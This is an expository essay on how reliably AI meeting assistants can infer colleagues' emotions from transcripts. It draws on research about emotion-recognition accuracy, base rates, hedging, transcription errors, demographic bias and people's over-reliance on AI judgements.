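Most meeting assistants write summaries from text, so they usually base a label such as "resentful" on a person's words and on what the language model has learned about how people talk. If Priya had said "I'm annoyed about this", her words would have been excellent evidence of annoyance, even without her face or voice. But she named no feeling, and it is less clear how much words reveal in such cases.

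### Authors and readers of the same posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether readers can tell which emotions writers say they expressed in a text. In the study, 123 people in the United States sent in screenshots of 729 social media posts they had written in the past year. For each post, they ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three of them shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also labelled every post, with much the same instructions.

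The results include precision, recall and a combination of the two called F1. Suppose authors ticked "anger" for ten posts, and a reader ticked it for eight, four of which were among the authors' ten. The reader's precision, the share of labels that are correct, is 4/8, or 0.50. The reader's recall, the share of the authors' labels that the reader found, is 4/10, or 0.40. The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

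which gives 0.44 here. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. The figures below are "macro" averages: Li and colleagues calculated each score separately for every emotion and then averaged them, so grief counts as much as joy.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People who shared the author's demographics | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
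| Other people | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Li and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if both assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose an author and a reader each call 10 out of 100 posts angry, and they agree about 90 of the 100. They would agree by chance on about 82, nearly all of them posts that neither calls angry. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Despite the 90% agreement, the reader is right about only five of the ten posts they called angry. In the study, kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, so even the best result was about as good as this example.

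The models did better than people on most emotions, although readers who shared the author's demographics matched or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity. The models did better because they found more of the emotions that authors had ticked, but their labels were no more likely to be right than those from demographically similar readers. On average across the emotions, about six in ten labels from either the models or these readers did not match the author's.

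High recall would be useful in a tool that flags posts for a human moderator to check. In a meeting summary, leaving out an emotion usually does little harm, whereas a wrong one becomes part of a record about a colleague. An assistant could make fewer mistakes by labelling only the clearest cases, which the study suggests are those where the author more or less states the emotion. Readers and models matched the authors almost perfectly when the language was explicit, such as "happy" in a joyful post or "thank you" in a grateful one.

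Readers judged emotions poorly when the text gave few clues. One author introduced a pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many of the mismatched posts were Reddit comments that readers saw without the rest of the discussion. Some authors also ticked "neutral" for posts that contained emotional language. Marcus's "I'm worried about testing time" could be similar.

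Telling the models the author's age, gender and race did not improve their median F1, which stayed at 0.40. Asking a second model to confirm a label may not help much either, because the models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, but the labels they assigned were not correct more often than the readers' labels.

### From posts to meetings

Li and colleagues' figures do not apply directly to meetings. Only 44% of the posts were text alone. The rest included an image that readers and models could see, which a transcript does not have. People often write posts to express a feeling, whereas people in meetings are usually trying to decide something. The people who wrote the posts also labelled what each post expressed, not what they felt when they wrote it, and someone can post a cheerful picture on a miserable day. These differences suggest that reading a colleague's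 feelings from a transcript would be harder.

Other differences suggest that the test understates how well an assistant could do. With 28 options, a reader who ticked "joy" where the author had ticked "excitement" got no credit, although a manager might not care about the distinction. Some authors seem to have labelled their posts carelessly. A transcript also includes the conversation around a remark, which the Reddit comments lacked. Far more capable models have since replaced all five that Li and colleagues tested, so an F1 of 0.40 doesn't show how well a current assistant would do.

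Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the newest models, but more recent studies have compared self-reports with other kinds of text. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest. It used 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who also rated how content, sad and energized they felt at the time. The researchers trained programs on some people's recordings and tested them on other people's. The predictions correlated with the self-reports at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for energy and 0.24 for sadness, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the recordings.

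Programs that used only the transcribed words did almost as well, at 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. When the researchers hid words such as "happy" and "angry", these scores fell by just 0.02 to 0.04. This is good evidence that text can reveal something about feelings a speaker does not name. The text model, RoBERTa, dates from 2019, so a current one might detect more.

However, Koch and colleagues had asked people to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings, which is close to asking them directly which emotions they felt. Predictions also generally improved as recordings got longer, up to about 30 seconds, and Priya's reply would take about three seconds. Koch and colleagues suggest that programs might do better if they adapted to individual speakers. To do that, a meeting assistant would have to collect Priya's own reports of being unhappy, along with examples of how she talks at those times.

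El-Tawil and colleagues found that text models, like audio models, matched strangers' ratings better than speakers' self-reports. On transcripts of the MuSE recordings, their two text models' predictions of valence had concordances of 0.62 and 0.64 with strangers' ratings, and 0.32 and 0.31 with the speakers' own.

Readers also tend to miss feelings when the writer is describing an emotional event. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand emotions, includes 500 stories each labeled by the person who lived through the events and by five outside readers. The readers broadly agreed with the writers about which emotions were common, but they assigned fewer emotions and rated negative ones as slightly less intense. A few emotions, including "lonely" and "guilty", were relatively more prominent in the readers' labels.

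### Why models do so well on emotional intelligence tests

These modest results seem to conflict with the findings of Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025). In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, they gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when researchers first validated them. Three of the tests are about how to manage emotions. On the other two, which are mainly about what somebody in a story feels, the models scored 78% and 85%, compared with 60% and 67% for people.

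This is strong evidence that language models have learned a lot about emotions, and newer models have probably learned more. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that models did well on standard psychological tests of understanding people's thoughts and emotions. They scored lower than people on sharing those emotions, but a meeting summary only requires understanding them.

The two kinds of result are compatible because the tests measure something different. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test taker chooses what Alfonso is most likely to feel: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso is fictional, so the correct answer, presumably relief, comes from a theory about which kinds of situation produce which emotions rather than from a person's own report.

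Suppose 60 out of 100 real employees in this position would mainly feel relief, and the other 40 would feel something else, such as worry about who comes next. A model that answers "relief" would be right every time on the test but wrong about 40 of the employees. Making the model better at the test would not fix this, because "relief" is already the best available answer. To do better, the model would need information about the particular employee.

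Some test questions also supply information that a meeting transcript rarely has, such as a person's physical sensations. In one, Rachel is at a concert by her favourite band. She feels like singing and dancing, her heart beats faster and she wishes the moment could last forever. Schlegel and colleagues caution that emotional situations in natural conversation are often ambiguous or incomplete.

Research on people supports the distinction between knowing about emotions and reading a particular person. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* discusses common tests of how well people decode nonverbal signs of emotion. In the few studies its authors know of that also measured how accurately people inferred others' moment-to-moment thoughts and feelings, the two measures were unrelated.

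Agreement with experts can also be a poor substitute for agreement with the person whose feelings are being judged. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), people rated how understood and cared for they felt in supportive conversations, and outsiders rated the same conversations. Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with the self-reports at a median kappa of 0.33, and trained experts' ratings at only 0.11. Agreement was low partly because the people receiving support mostly used the top of the scale.

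### Scripted conversations

Researchers also test models on emotion recognition in conversation, where a system labels the emotion in each remark of a dialogue. This task seems much closer to a meeting assistant's work, but the data differ from real meetings. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* reports that the popular datasets come from scripted television shows or materials for language learners, and that most datasets for this task have no self-reports. Scripted characters have no feelings to report, so the only possible ground truth is what viewers think. A model can therefore score very well by understanding a scene as the audience does, which is easier because scriptwriters try to make scenes clear to the audience.

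In the study's customer-service dialogues, outsiders agreed most with participants' self-reports on neutral messages, gratitude and anger. Customers often state gratitude outright, and they have little reason to hide anger from what they believe is a chatbot, whereas colleagues have more reason to hide it because they have to keep working together.

Newer datasets are designed to capture subtler emotions. *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026) describes emotions in ordinary language instead of using a fixed list. Annotators then sorted these descriptions into categories and labeled about half of them neutral. An assistant that looks for a feeling behind every remark would therefore often find one where there was little emotion to report.

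A model can also explain a wrong label convincingly. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes a language model that labelled an angry "What the hell is this?" from an acted recording as "sad", explaining that the phrase was "a common indicator of sadness or frustration". The study used early models such as Llama 2, and a current assistant would be less likely to make such an obvious mistake. But it could write an equally plausible explanation for calling Priya resentful, and its only evidence would still be her seven words.

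### How well people read each other

Psychologists can measure how accurately people infer one another's thoughts and feelings. They film a conversation and play it back to one of the speakers, who stops the recording wherever they remember thinking or feeling something and writes it down. Other people watch or listen up to the same points and guess what the speaker wrote. Researchers call the resulting score empathic accuracy.

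Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, used this method to compare transcripts with sound and video. In conversations somewhat like a work meeting, pairs of students had eight minutes to argue about which films of the past ten years were the most influential, and whoever got more of their choices onto the final list won two dollars. The researchers selected 16 moments from six speakers. Half involved mainly thoughts, such as "Why am I doing this?", and half involved mainly feelings, such as "bored" and "beaten".

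Another 197 students then tried to infer these thoughts and feelings. Each guess could earn up to 2 points, for a maximum of 32. The scoring was fairly generous. A student who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned 1 point when the right answer was "BORED!" The table gives the average scores for students who had the standard instruction to infer both thoughts and feelings.

| What the students had | Average score out of 32 |
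|---|---|
| Video with sound | 9.06 |
| Sound only | 8.86 |
| Transcript | 6.12 |
| Silent video | 4.15 |

Students given only a transcript earned about 19% of the available points. This was much better than guessing, since a sample of students' answers averaged 1.89 when shuffled to no longer match the moments. Hearing the voices raised the score by nearly half, but adding video made almost no further difference. Students who had to infer only feelings did not do much better. On the eight moments involving feelings, they scored 3.38 out of 16 with a transcript and 5.20 with video and sound.

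The study is small, and its method may favour words, because the speakers heard themselves again before reporting what they had felt. But it shows that a transcript loses useful information. Zaki et al. (2009) are too favourable to transcripts when they summarize this experiment and an earlier one as showing that words alone allow about as much accuracy as words with pictures. In the earlier experiment, people without the picture could still hear the speakers' voices, and in Hall and Schmid Mast's, the transcript group scored about a third lower than the video group.

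Koch and colleagues' finding that the voice added little to the words seems to contradict this. They measured features such as pitch and loudness in recordings from many phones and rooms, and suggest that the varying equipment may have distorted these features. Their participants were also asked to talk about how they felt. The students arguing about films were trying to win, so their words were less likely to describe their feelings, and their tone could add more. Most meetings are more like that argument.

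Accuracy also depends on the speaker. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes "transparency", the degree to which people's words match what is in their heads. Earlier studies found that observers do better when speakers say what they are thinking as they think it. People may be less transparent without meaning to deceive anyone, because they are being considerate or cautious, or because of the norms of their culture.

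Some people are also harder to read for reasons other than holding back their feelings. In *Do you feel me?*, a study of how well people understand emotions across autistic and non-autistic groups, participants identified sadness and happiness less accurately in autistic narrators than in non-autistic ones. Their accuracy for anger and fear was about equal.

### What colleagues know, and what they think they know

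Dana knows Priya, which could help her interpret the remark. Hodges and Kezer point out that knowing how a co-worker feels about overtime, for example, may help someone infer that co-worker's thoughts in a way that isn't possible with a stranger. Dana may remember that Priya argued for a later date last week, or that the two of them have joked about this before. An assistant with only the transcript of one meeting doesn't have this information.

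Familiarity can also make people too confident. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that people overestimate how well they communicate with those they are close to. So Priya might make a dry joke and assume Dana will take it as one, and Dana might be equally sure she has understood it.

Written words make this worse. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) found in five experiments that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email, which lacks gesture, emphasis and intonation. It argues that writers "hear" the tone they intend and, because they find it hard to set aside their own perspective, fail to appreciate that the reader may hear another. A transcript lacks the same cues, and because Priya was speaking, she did not choose her words to be read and had no chance to add a smiley or rewrite the sentence.

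Readers can fill in the missing tone with what they expect to hear. Epley and Kruger (2005) give an example from American football. Because of the stereotype that bad guys wear black, an aggressive tackle might look like unnecessary roughness from a player in a black uniform but like a fair hit from one in aqua. A short kick through the posts would count as a field goal whatever the player was wearing. Like the kick, "Priya agreed to the 14th" needs little interpretation. Her "Again" is open to interpretation, as the tackle is, so someone who already thinks of her as difficult will probably hear resentment in it.

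No published study seems to have checked emotion labels from real work meetings against what the participants said they felt. Such a study would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could record meetings with everyone's consent, ask each participant soon afterwards what they felt at particular moments, and compare the answers with labels an assistant produced from the transcript. Participants would need to know that their employer could not see their answers, or they might be as guarded as they were in the meeting. Until someone does this, we can only infer how accurate emotion labels in meeting summaries are from studies of posts, diaries, stories and arguments about films.

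### Six readings of Priya's answer

Priya's "Fine. We'll do it your way. Again." may well express resentment, but the same words fit at least five other readings.

| Reading | What Priya could have meant | What might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Resentment towards Dana | "You always get your way, and I'm sick of it." | Priya saying so afterwards |
| Friendly teasing | "Here we go again", as a running joke | A laugh, or a history of such jokes |
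| Relief | "Any date will do, as long as we can stop discussing it." | Earlier signs that she cared little about the date |
| Worry about the launch | "We did it your way last time, and it went badly." | Problems with the previous launch |
| Approval | "Your way worked last time, so let's repeat it." | A successful previous launch, or a warm voice |
| Tiredness unrelated to Dana | "I have a headache and can't argue today." | Priya's own account |

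These readings can overlap, since Priya could be worried about the launch and also resent Dana for ignoring the problem. But they call for different responses. If Priya is worried, Dana should ask her about the launch. If she is resentful, Dana may need to talk to her about how the team makes decisions. If she was joking, Dana doesn't need to fix anything.

A recording of her voice would help with some of these. A laugh would make teasing more likely, and a warm tone would suggest approval. But resentment, worry and a headache could all produce the same flat voice.

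Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, explains why a more capable model would not necessarily solve the problem. For two of the readings, it gives

P(resentful | words) / P(teasing | words) = [P(words | resentful) / P(words | teasing)] × [P(resentful) / P(teasing)]

The first fraction on the right compares how likely Priya would be to say these words if she were resentful with how likely she would be to say them if she were teasing. If the two are equally likely, the fraction is 1 and her words favour neither reading. The answer then depends entirely on the last fraction, which compares how common resentment and teasing are in situations like this one. A better model may estimate that fraction more accurately, but the estimate would still be about people in general.

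This kind of general knowledge can improve accuracy. In Hodges and Kezer's experiment, 326 White American students watched filmed interviews with men from the Middle East and inferred the men's thoughts. Students who relied more on stereotypes did better, contrary to the researchers' prediction, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had expected. Stereotypes help when they happen to fit the person. If an assistant relied on them, Priya's label would come partly from beliefs about people like her. Language models can reproduce stereotypes too. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answering as a physically disabled person overused "frustration".

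More text about Priya could help the assistant interpret her answer. If it also had notes from the last launch showing that Dana's plan had caused a week of delays, it would be more likely that Priya was worried and less likely that she approved. The assistant could then tell Dana about the delays, which Priya may have been referring to, and quote Priya's answer alongside them.

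## How often a label about one colleague would be wrong

When a feeling is rare, a detector that is right most of the time can still be wrong about most of the people it labels as having it. How common the feeling is therefore matters as much as how well the detector works.

### A year of meetings

Suppose a team of ten people all attend the same 200 meetings in a year, for a total of 2,000 person-meetings (one person in one meeting). Suppose also that people are frustrated in 5% of these, and that a detector catches 70% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These figures are all illustrative.

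| | Frustrated | Not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "frustrated" | 70 | 190 | 260 |
| Not labelled | 30 | 1,710 | 1,740 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Nearly three in four of the detector's labels are false, since only 70 of 260 (27%) are correct. A vendor could still truthfully advertise 89% accuracy, because the detector is right in 1,780 of the 2,000 cases, but a program that never labelled anyone would be 95% accurate. On average, each colleague receives 19 false labels and 7 correct ones a year.

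A label still raises the probability of frustration from 5% to 27%. That might be enough reason for a manager to ask someone how things are going, but it does not justify writing "Priya was frustrated" in a record.

To reach 90% precision while still catching 70 real cases, the detector could issue only about 8 false labels a year, which means wrongly flagging about 0.4% of the people who are not frustrated instead of 10%.

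### How common the feeling has to be

If b is the share of person-meetings with real frustration, c the share of real cases that the detector catches, and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

precision = c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

With c at 70% and f at 10%, precision depends on b as follows.

| Real frustration | Correct labels | False labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 198 | 7% |
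| 5% | 70 | 190 | 27% |
| 20% | 280 | 160 | 64% |
| 50% | 700 | 100 | 88% |

More than 90% of "frustrated" labels would be correct only if people were frustrated in more than 56% of cases. That could happen in a meeting that announces redundancies, but readers could guess the mood there from the agenda. The detector would probably also wrongly flag more people in such a meeting, since sad or frightened people might sound frustrated.

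By this calculation, labels are wrong most often when an assistant labels everyone in every meeting by default. When Dana asks how Priya took the new date, she may have noticed something, which would make frustration more likely than in a randomly chosen meeting. But that extra evidence is Dana's own impression, so an answer that seems to confirm it may add little to what she already suspected.

### Confidence and leaving things out

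A detector could give a confidence with each label. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, note that language models can be reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key. For emotions, developers mostly have strangers' ratings, so a calibrated confidence would show how often strangers agree with a label, not how often the person does. A detector can also lose calibration in a new setting. One tuned on complaint calls, where many people are angry, would be overconfident about anger in a planning meeting.

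A system with a usable confidence score can abstain, which means withholding an answer when the score is too low. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to work by Chow in 1970 on trading the cost of errors against the cost of declining to answer. For a meeting summary, suppose that a false label does harm F and that leaving out a real feeling does harm M. Writing the label is worthwhile only if the probability p that it is correct satisfies

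p > F / (F + M)

If a false label is nine times as harmful as an omission, the assistant should include a label only when it is more than 90% likely to be correct. The right ratio is a matter of judgment, though omissions usually do little harm.

A detector that abstained more often would produce more reliable labels. If the one in the example caught only the 20 clearest cases and made 2 false flags, 20 of its 22 labels (91%) would be correct. But as with the social media posts, the clearest cases would mostly be people who more or less said how they felt. An assistant can report those statements directly, so it gains little from the inference.

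Setting the threshold is also difficult. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers have not fully agreed on how to turn the probabilities a language model assigns to text into a score for abstaining, and that small changes to the examples in a prompt can outweigh the effects researchers are trying to measure. A threshold that worked in a developer's tests might therefore stop working when an employer rewrites the assistant's instructions.

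### Does "seemed frustrated" help?

Softening the label from "Priya was frustrated" to "Priya seemed frustrated" would still overstate the evidence. At 27% precision, an accurate hedge would be "Priya was probably not frustrated, though it is more likely than usual that she was", which is impractical in a meeting summary.

Hedges make readers more careful. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), participants saw hard geography questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They tended to rely less on hedged answers. Earlier work had found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so the plain "Priya was frustrated" may be the riskiest wording. The effect of a hedge varies by language, though. The study recruited 45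 bilingual people for each language it compared with English, and those who spoke Japanese relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Unlike the participants, someone reading about Priya can't look up the right answer.

Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated this when they read the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated less when the wording matched the model's own confidence. This is good evidence for hedging when a system has a meaningful estimate of its own confidence. It also suggests caution about adding reasons, because "Priya seemed frustrated, judging by her short answer and her camera" may convince more readers than "Priya seemed frustrated" without being more accurate.

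Words like "seems" are imprecise. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that in answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, "seems" went with an average probability of 0.74 and "seems like" with 0.49. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when an event was common or its consequences were severe. So "seemed frustrated" might sound more certain when readers already think the colleague is often frustrated.

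The most relevant evidence about judging people comes from research on gossip. Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, found that untrustworthy gossip strongly influenced how participants evaluated a person. According to Humboldt University's *Emotions persist*, participants were free to take into account the signs that the information was unreliable. ZME Science reports that a second experiment found the same for positive information, and concludes that words such as "allegedly" do little to prevent prejudice. Gossip about someone's conduct is probably more memorable than a remark about their mood, so a label such as "seemed frustrated" may have a weaker effect.

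Even a hedge that works may be lost in the next summary. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked language models to rewrite sentences from science and medicine without changing their meaning. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, raised the certainty of 16% and 17% after one paraphrase. When instructed to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of the science sentences.

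Changes were much rarer when models rewrote the findings sections of whole radiology reports. They affected 2% to 5% of sentences, although Belem and colleagues validated that measurement less thoroughly. Meeting summaries often feed into weekly digests and performance review notes, and "seemed frustrated" could become "was frustrated" at any of those steps.

### Wrong words and wrong speakers

So far the example has assumed that the assistant knows what people said and who said it. Mistakes in the transcript add more false labels. If speech recognition drops "not" from "I'm not worried about testing time", the assistant will report a worry that Marcus denied.

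*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts* (2024) measured the effect of transcription errors on IEMOCAP, the acted conversations described earlier. A system that read only the transcript chose the correct emotion out of four 62% of the time when the word error rate was 13%, and 53% of the time when it was 40%. Systems that combined the transcript with the audio lost only about four percentage points. Emotional speech may be hard to transcribe, since *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* reports that even laboratory recordings can produce high error rates.

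Real meetings can be near the bad end of that range. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested commercial systems on 129 office meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room, and found word error rates of 30% to 39%. People talked over one another about 30% of the time, which makes transcription harder and inflates the measured error rate, because simultaneous words have no single correct order. Transcription should be more accurate on a video call where everyone has their own microphone.

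The systems also mixed up speakers. About 6% to 16% of the speech they grouped under one speaker's label came from somebody else, and this rose to 10% to 21% when the researchers added background noise. Vispute and colleagues developed a competing product, so they had an interest in showing these weaknesses, but they used recordings from a public benchmark.

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a recorded meeting. One person offered to explain something, a second said "Yeah", a third asked whether the code had good annotations, and the first replied that it was full of "rubbish". The software merged all four turns and attributed them to the second person, who had only said "Yeah". An assistant looking for frustration could easily have labeled her frustrated because of the first person's remark.

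Such mix-ups limit precision even if a detector never misreads a feeling. If the transcript attributed one in ten frustrated remarks to the wrong person, about one in ten of the detector's labels would be false. A target of 90% precision would then leave no room for misread feelings.

The problem grows if an assistant remembers people from one meeting to the next. The 129 meetings involved 12 people, but two of the commercial set-ups that Vispute and colleagues tested produced 71 and 75 separate identities. Splitting one person into several identities scatters their history, but merging two people is worse for the individual because one colleague's record then contains another's remarks.

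Participants can correct some of these errors during the meeting. In a simulation by He and colleagues, brief corrections cut the amount of speech credited to the wrong person by 53%. Checking afterwards is slow because, as *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) notes, someone has to find the moment in the recording and listen to it. A colleague who never sees the summary can't ask for that check.

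### Who gets the wrong labels

In the example, each of the ten colleagues received 19 false labels because the detector made mistakes about everyone at the same rate. Real systems make mistakes about some people more often than others.

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which contained many features of African American Vernacular English. African American annotators fluent in the dialect supplied the ground truth for those tweets. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly found anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini's rate of false anger labels was 2.8 times as high on the dialect-heavy tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often. Its average precision across all emotions did not reveal the problem, since it was 0.55 for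 the whole sample and 0.57 for the dialect-heavy tweets.

Only three of the study's annotators spoke the dialect, and they were judging other people's tweets. Some of the false anger labels came from swearing, which is less common in meetings. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and the models are old. But if a ratio of 2.8 applied to the example, a colleague who spoke the dialect would receive about 53 false labels a year instead of 19, and only 12% of the labels about that person would be correct.

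In 2018, Lauren Rhue reported a similar pattern in faces. Two commercial systems read more negative emotion in photographs of Black professional basketball players than in those of white players. Newer systems may do better, but their training images are still a concern. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) reports that only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin tone.

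The evidence on gender has changed more. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models followed stereotypes when given a situation and a person's gender. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), Herbert, Sun and colleagues gave six models 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, once as men and once as women, and compared how often each of 26 emotions came up. GPT-5 mini showed no significant difference for any emotion. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and LLaMA each showed significant differences for one or two.

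Herbert and colleagues interpret the differences as bias, but only four of their 155 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about eight at the usual threshold. Their method compares totals, so it could miss changes that cancel out. Still, crude stereotyping like that found in 2024 seems to be less of a problem when models choose from a fixed list.

Stereotypes may persist in other tasks. When *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gave language models a nationality and a gender to adopt, the models attributed anger more to men, sadness and fear more to women, and shame more to people from the Asia-Pacific region. These patterns only partly matched data from real people. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) had models that process images write stories, and most of the models used more emotion words about female characters. A free-form meeting summary is more like this task than like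 a fixed list, because the assistant also decides whose feelings to mention. It may also have to guess a person's gender, and *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists such assumptions about speakers among the errors in dialogue summaries.

Errors about men tend to go in the other direction. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where users tag each post with their own mood. Every type of classifier, including language models, made more errors on men's posts than on women's, either by confusing positive and negative moods or by finding no emotion. Human readers showed a similar gap on a different dataset, mislabelling 27.8% of men's descriptions of emotional events and 23.6% of women's.

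The gap was smallest for the tags "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry", so it may matter less for the labels most likely to cause trouble at work. The gap could still distort comparisons between teams. In 48% of the combinations of model and mood that Smirnov and colleagues tested, a group of women would appear to express the mood at least 10% more often than a group of men who in fact expressed it just as often. They did not test the large commercial models, because doing so would have meant sending users' posts to outside companies.

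If speech recognition makes more mistakes with the words of second-language speakers and people with unfamiliar accents, emotion labels based on the transcript will tend to be less accurate for them too. Dorn and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that Zoom's captions are significantly less accurate for African American Vernacular English. Few studies have directly measured how accurate emotion labels are for second-language speakers in meetings.

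Even with a perfect transcript, an assistant could mislabel a colleague's emotions, because habits of speech differ between languages. Rathi and colleagues note that Japanese speakers commonly use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" by default, while German speakers use more expressions of certainty. Someone who carries these habits into English might sound hesitant or impatient when they feel neither.

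Autistic colleagues face a similar risk, because a model trained on labels from listeners like those in *Do you feel me?* could learn those listeners' mistakes about autistic speakers.

A developer could try to even out these errors by setting a different threshold for each group. But the assistant would then need to know each colleague's race, gender, dialect and first language, and whether they are autistic. That information is far more sensitive than anything else it would need to summarize a meeting about a launch date.

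## Harms to the person who is labelled

Nineteen false labels a year would do a colleague little harm if nobody read them. The argument that emotion labels hurt people depends on four claims:

1. The assistant writes the label into a record.
2. Other people read the label and believe it.
3. Their belief changes how they treat the person.
4. The person cannot easily correct the record.

Each of these claims is open to dispute, and none holds in every case, but even rare harms can add up when an assistant issues hundreds of labels. The ten-person team in the earlier example received 190 false labels in a year. If one in fifty led someone to treat a colleague worse, that would be about four cases in that team that year.

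### Writing the label down

A written label of someone's emotion lasts longer than a spoken remark and is separated from its context. If Marcus tells Dana over coffee that Priya seemed annoyed, Dana can take into account what she knows about Marcus, and both of them may have forgotten the remark by Friday. Someone who reads "Priya was resentful" in a meeting summary eight months later won't know about the running joke or the headache that might have explained her tone.

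Many labels never enter a shared record. Dana's chat with Copilot is private, and if she reads the answer and closes the window, the label may never reach anyone else. That makes a private answer less risky than a summary that goes to everyone. But Dana can paste the answer into an email, and an employer that keeps meeting transcripts makes it possible to generate new labels later. For example, a manager could ask Copilot next year how Priya felt about each of the last five launches.

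Employers may not need new equipment to infer workers' emotions. *WELD* (2025) describes a dataset of workers' facial expressions that researchers collected over several years at one organization, using its existing security infrastructure. The workers did not have to do anything, whereas they would have had to charge and wear wearable sensors. Employers can also buy software for meetings. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* mentions MorphCast, an app that analyses participants' emotions.

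### Believing it

Readers might ignore the labels, because they know that AI makes mistakes and many of them know Priya. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, is the most thorough test of whether people resist an AI system's view of someone's emotions. It reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants.

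In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Each face was a blend of a sad and a happy photograph in known proportions, so Glickman and Sharot knew the right answers. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It classified 65% of new sets as more sad, exaggerating the slight human bias.

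Next, 50 new participants judged 300 sets each. After each answer, they saw the program's answer and could change their own. When the program disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. In a separate experiment with no second opinion, people changed about 4% of their answers.

The participants' first answers, given before they saw the program's, also drifted towards "more sad". They gave that answer 49.9% of the time before working with the program, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The average shift was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. Another group saw other people's answers instead of the program's, and their judgements did not drift significantly.

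Glickman and Sharot gave two more groups false information about the source of the answers, which let them separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that an AI had produced them. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the other answer differed from their own.

| Real source of the other answer | Participants thought it was AI | Participants thought it was a person |
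|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| People | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Believing that an answer came from AI roughly doubled the rate in one case and nearly tripled it in the other. If the same held in an office, people would give more weight to "Priya was resentful" when it came from the assistant than when it came from a colleague.

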